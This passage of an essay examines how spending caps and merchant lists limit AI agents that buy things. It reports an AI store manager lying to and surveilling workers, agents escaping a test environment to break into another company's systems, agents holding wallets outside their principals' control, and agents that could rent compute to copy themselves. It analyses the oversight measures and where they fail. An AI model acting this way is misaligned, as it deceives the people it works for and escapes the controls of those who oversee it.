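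Labour is similar, since workers can't get back the time they spent on a task. The online marketplace RentAHuman lets agents hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent searches for people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once someone has done it. The platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. Semafor mentions that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

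The evidence that agents hire many people this way is weak. Artificial Studio (2026), a company blog that relays an investigation by the newspaper *Die Zeit*, reports that three people who had claimed a bot called Memeothy hired them admitted they had approached the bot themselves. The payments hadn't gone through RentAHuman. Someone else contacted hundreds of the platform's users and found none who had ever received a job. The blog is not a strong source, but the fact that people signed up doesn't show that they were hired.

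Lobstar Wilde's $500 tasks are a better example, although the account comes from its creator. The people who did the tasks appear not to have been harmed. Luna, an AI store manager in San Francisco, is more worrying. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists workers among those Luna harmed and notes that a system error led Luna to try to hire someone in Afghanistan. Compensating workers for surveillance does not undo it.

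Documented cases of agents buying computing power on their own initiative are harder to find. Cowbell's planned cover for runaway usage charges suggests that insurers expect large bills, but how an agent uses the computing power may be a bigger problem than the cost. For $20, it might rent enough to run more copies of itself or to attack a website, and a refund wouldn't undo the attack.

The best reply is to restrict what an agent can buy as well as how much it can spend. Most principals don't need an agent that can hire people or rent servers, and a list of approved merchants would exclude both. Sellers also provide some protection, since a person can refuse a suspicious job, but a worker who doesn't know what a task is for may not suspect anything. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have warned about agents paying people to do harm.

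A merchant list also works badly when one marketplace sells many kinds of services. An agent allowed to use a freelance website for translations can also hire someone there to photograph a stranger's house. The photograph could be harmful even if it costs less than a $50 cap, so the low-stakes argument seems to fail here unless a person or a reliable program checks what each job is for.

### Agents with money of their own

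A cap on the principal's card doesn't limit what the agent can spend from other sources. Suppose an agent can charge $100 a day to the card, but also earns $300 a day selling reports and receives that income in a stablecoin wallet it created. It can spend $400 a day, or more if it has saved some of the income.

Something like this has already happened, though neither agent set out to escape a cap. Strangers gave Lobstar Wilde most of what it later gave away, and Bankr created a wallet for Grok that no one at xAI managed.

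Clifford Chance's roundtable notes explain that an AI agent can't own assets or make contracts under existing law, so some person or company should be responsible for its money. But a blockchain doesn't check who owns a wallet. If two agents trade with each other and neither wallet belongs to a legal person, the blockchain records a payment that the law doesn't recognize, and someone who lost money to one of these agents might have nobody to sue. The participants said that people were already experimenting with such agent economies at the margins of the blockchain world.

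Principals can prevent much of the problem themselves by denying the agent the tools to create wallets and by having a program move any income above a set balance to an account the agent can't use. If such a program had kept Lobstar Wilde's wallet below $50,000, the strangers' tokens would not have increased what it could lose.

These measures depend on the agent staying within the software its principal set up. Stewarts describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident didn't involve payments, and it is weak evidence about ordinary shopping agents. But an agent able to break into other companies' computers might not need its principal's card, and Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes such agents.

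### Small steps that nobody understands

Christiano doesn't think low stakes make a situation safe. He warns that even if every big change has to happen in thousands of tiny pieces, things can gradually get worse when people don't understand the pieces.

Payments are easier to understand than most of what an AI system does. Each has an amount, a date and a payee, and a household can usually tell whether it needed what was bought. The warning therefore applies only weakly to a person who reads the monthly statement. It applies more to a company whose agents make thousands of payments a day to other software, because an employee may understand any one of them without knowing their combined effect.

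Some harms also appear only when many agents act at once. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents whose financial decisions affected each other. Decisions that protected each agent could cause a collective failure, as in a bank run, where each customer has good reason to withdraw money early but the bank can collapse if they all do. Rules for how the agents interacted helped a great deal, but no single rule worked best everywhere. Reviewing each payment separately would not catch this kind of failure, since each payment is reasonable by itself.

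Gradual changes in what agents buy could be just as hard to notice. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. If a company divided its orders equally among five suppliers, and one of them gained a percentage point a week by repeatedly improving its descriptions this way, that supplier's share would rise from 20% to 72% in a year. The shift could go unnoticed because every order would be within the cap, the goods would arrive and nobody would ask for a refund.

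An employee who compared each supplier's share every few months would notice the change, but one who only approved individual orders probably wouldn't. By the time the favoured supplier raised its prices, some of the others might have gone out of business.
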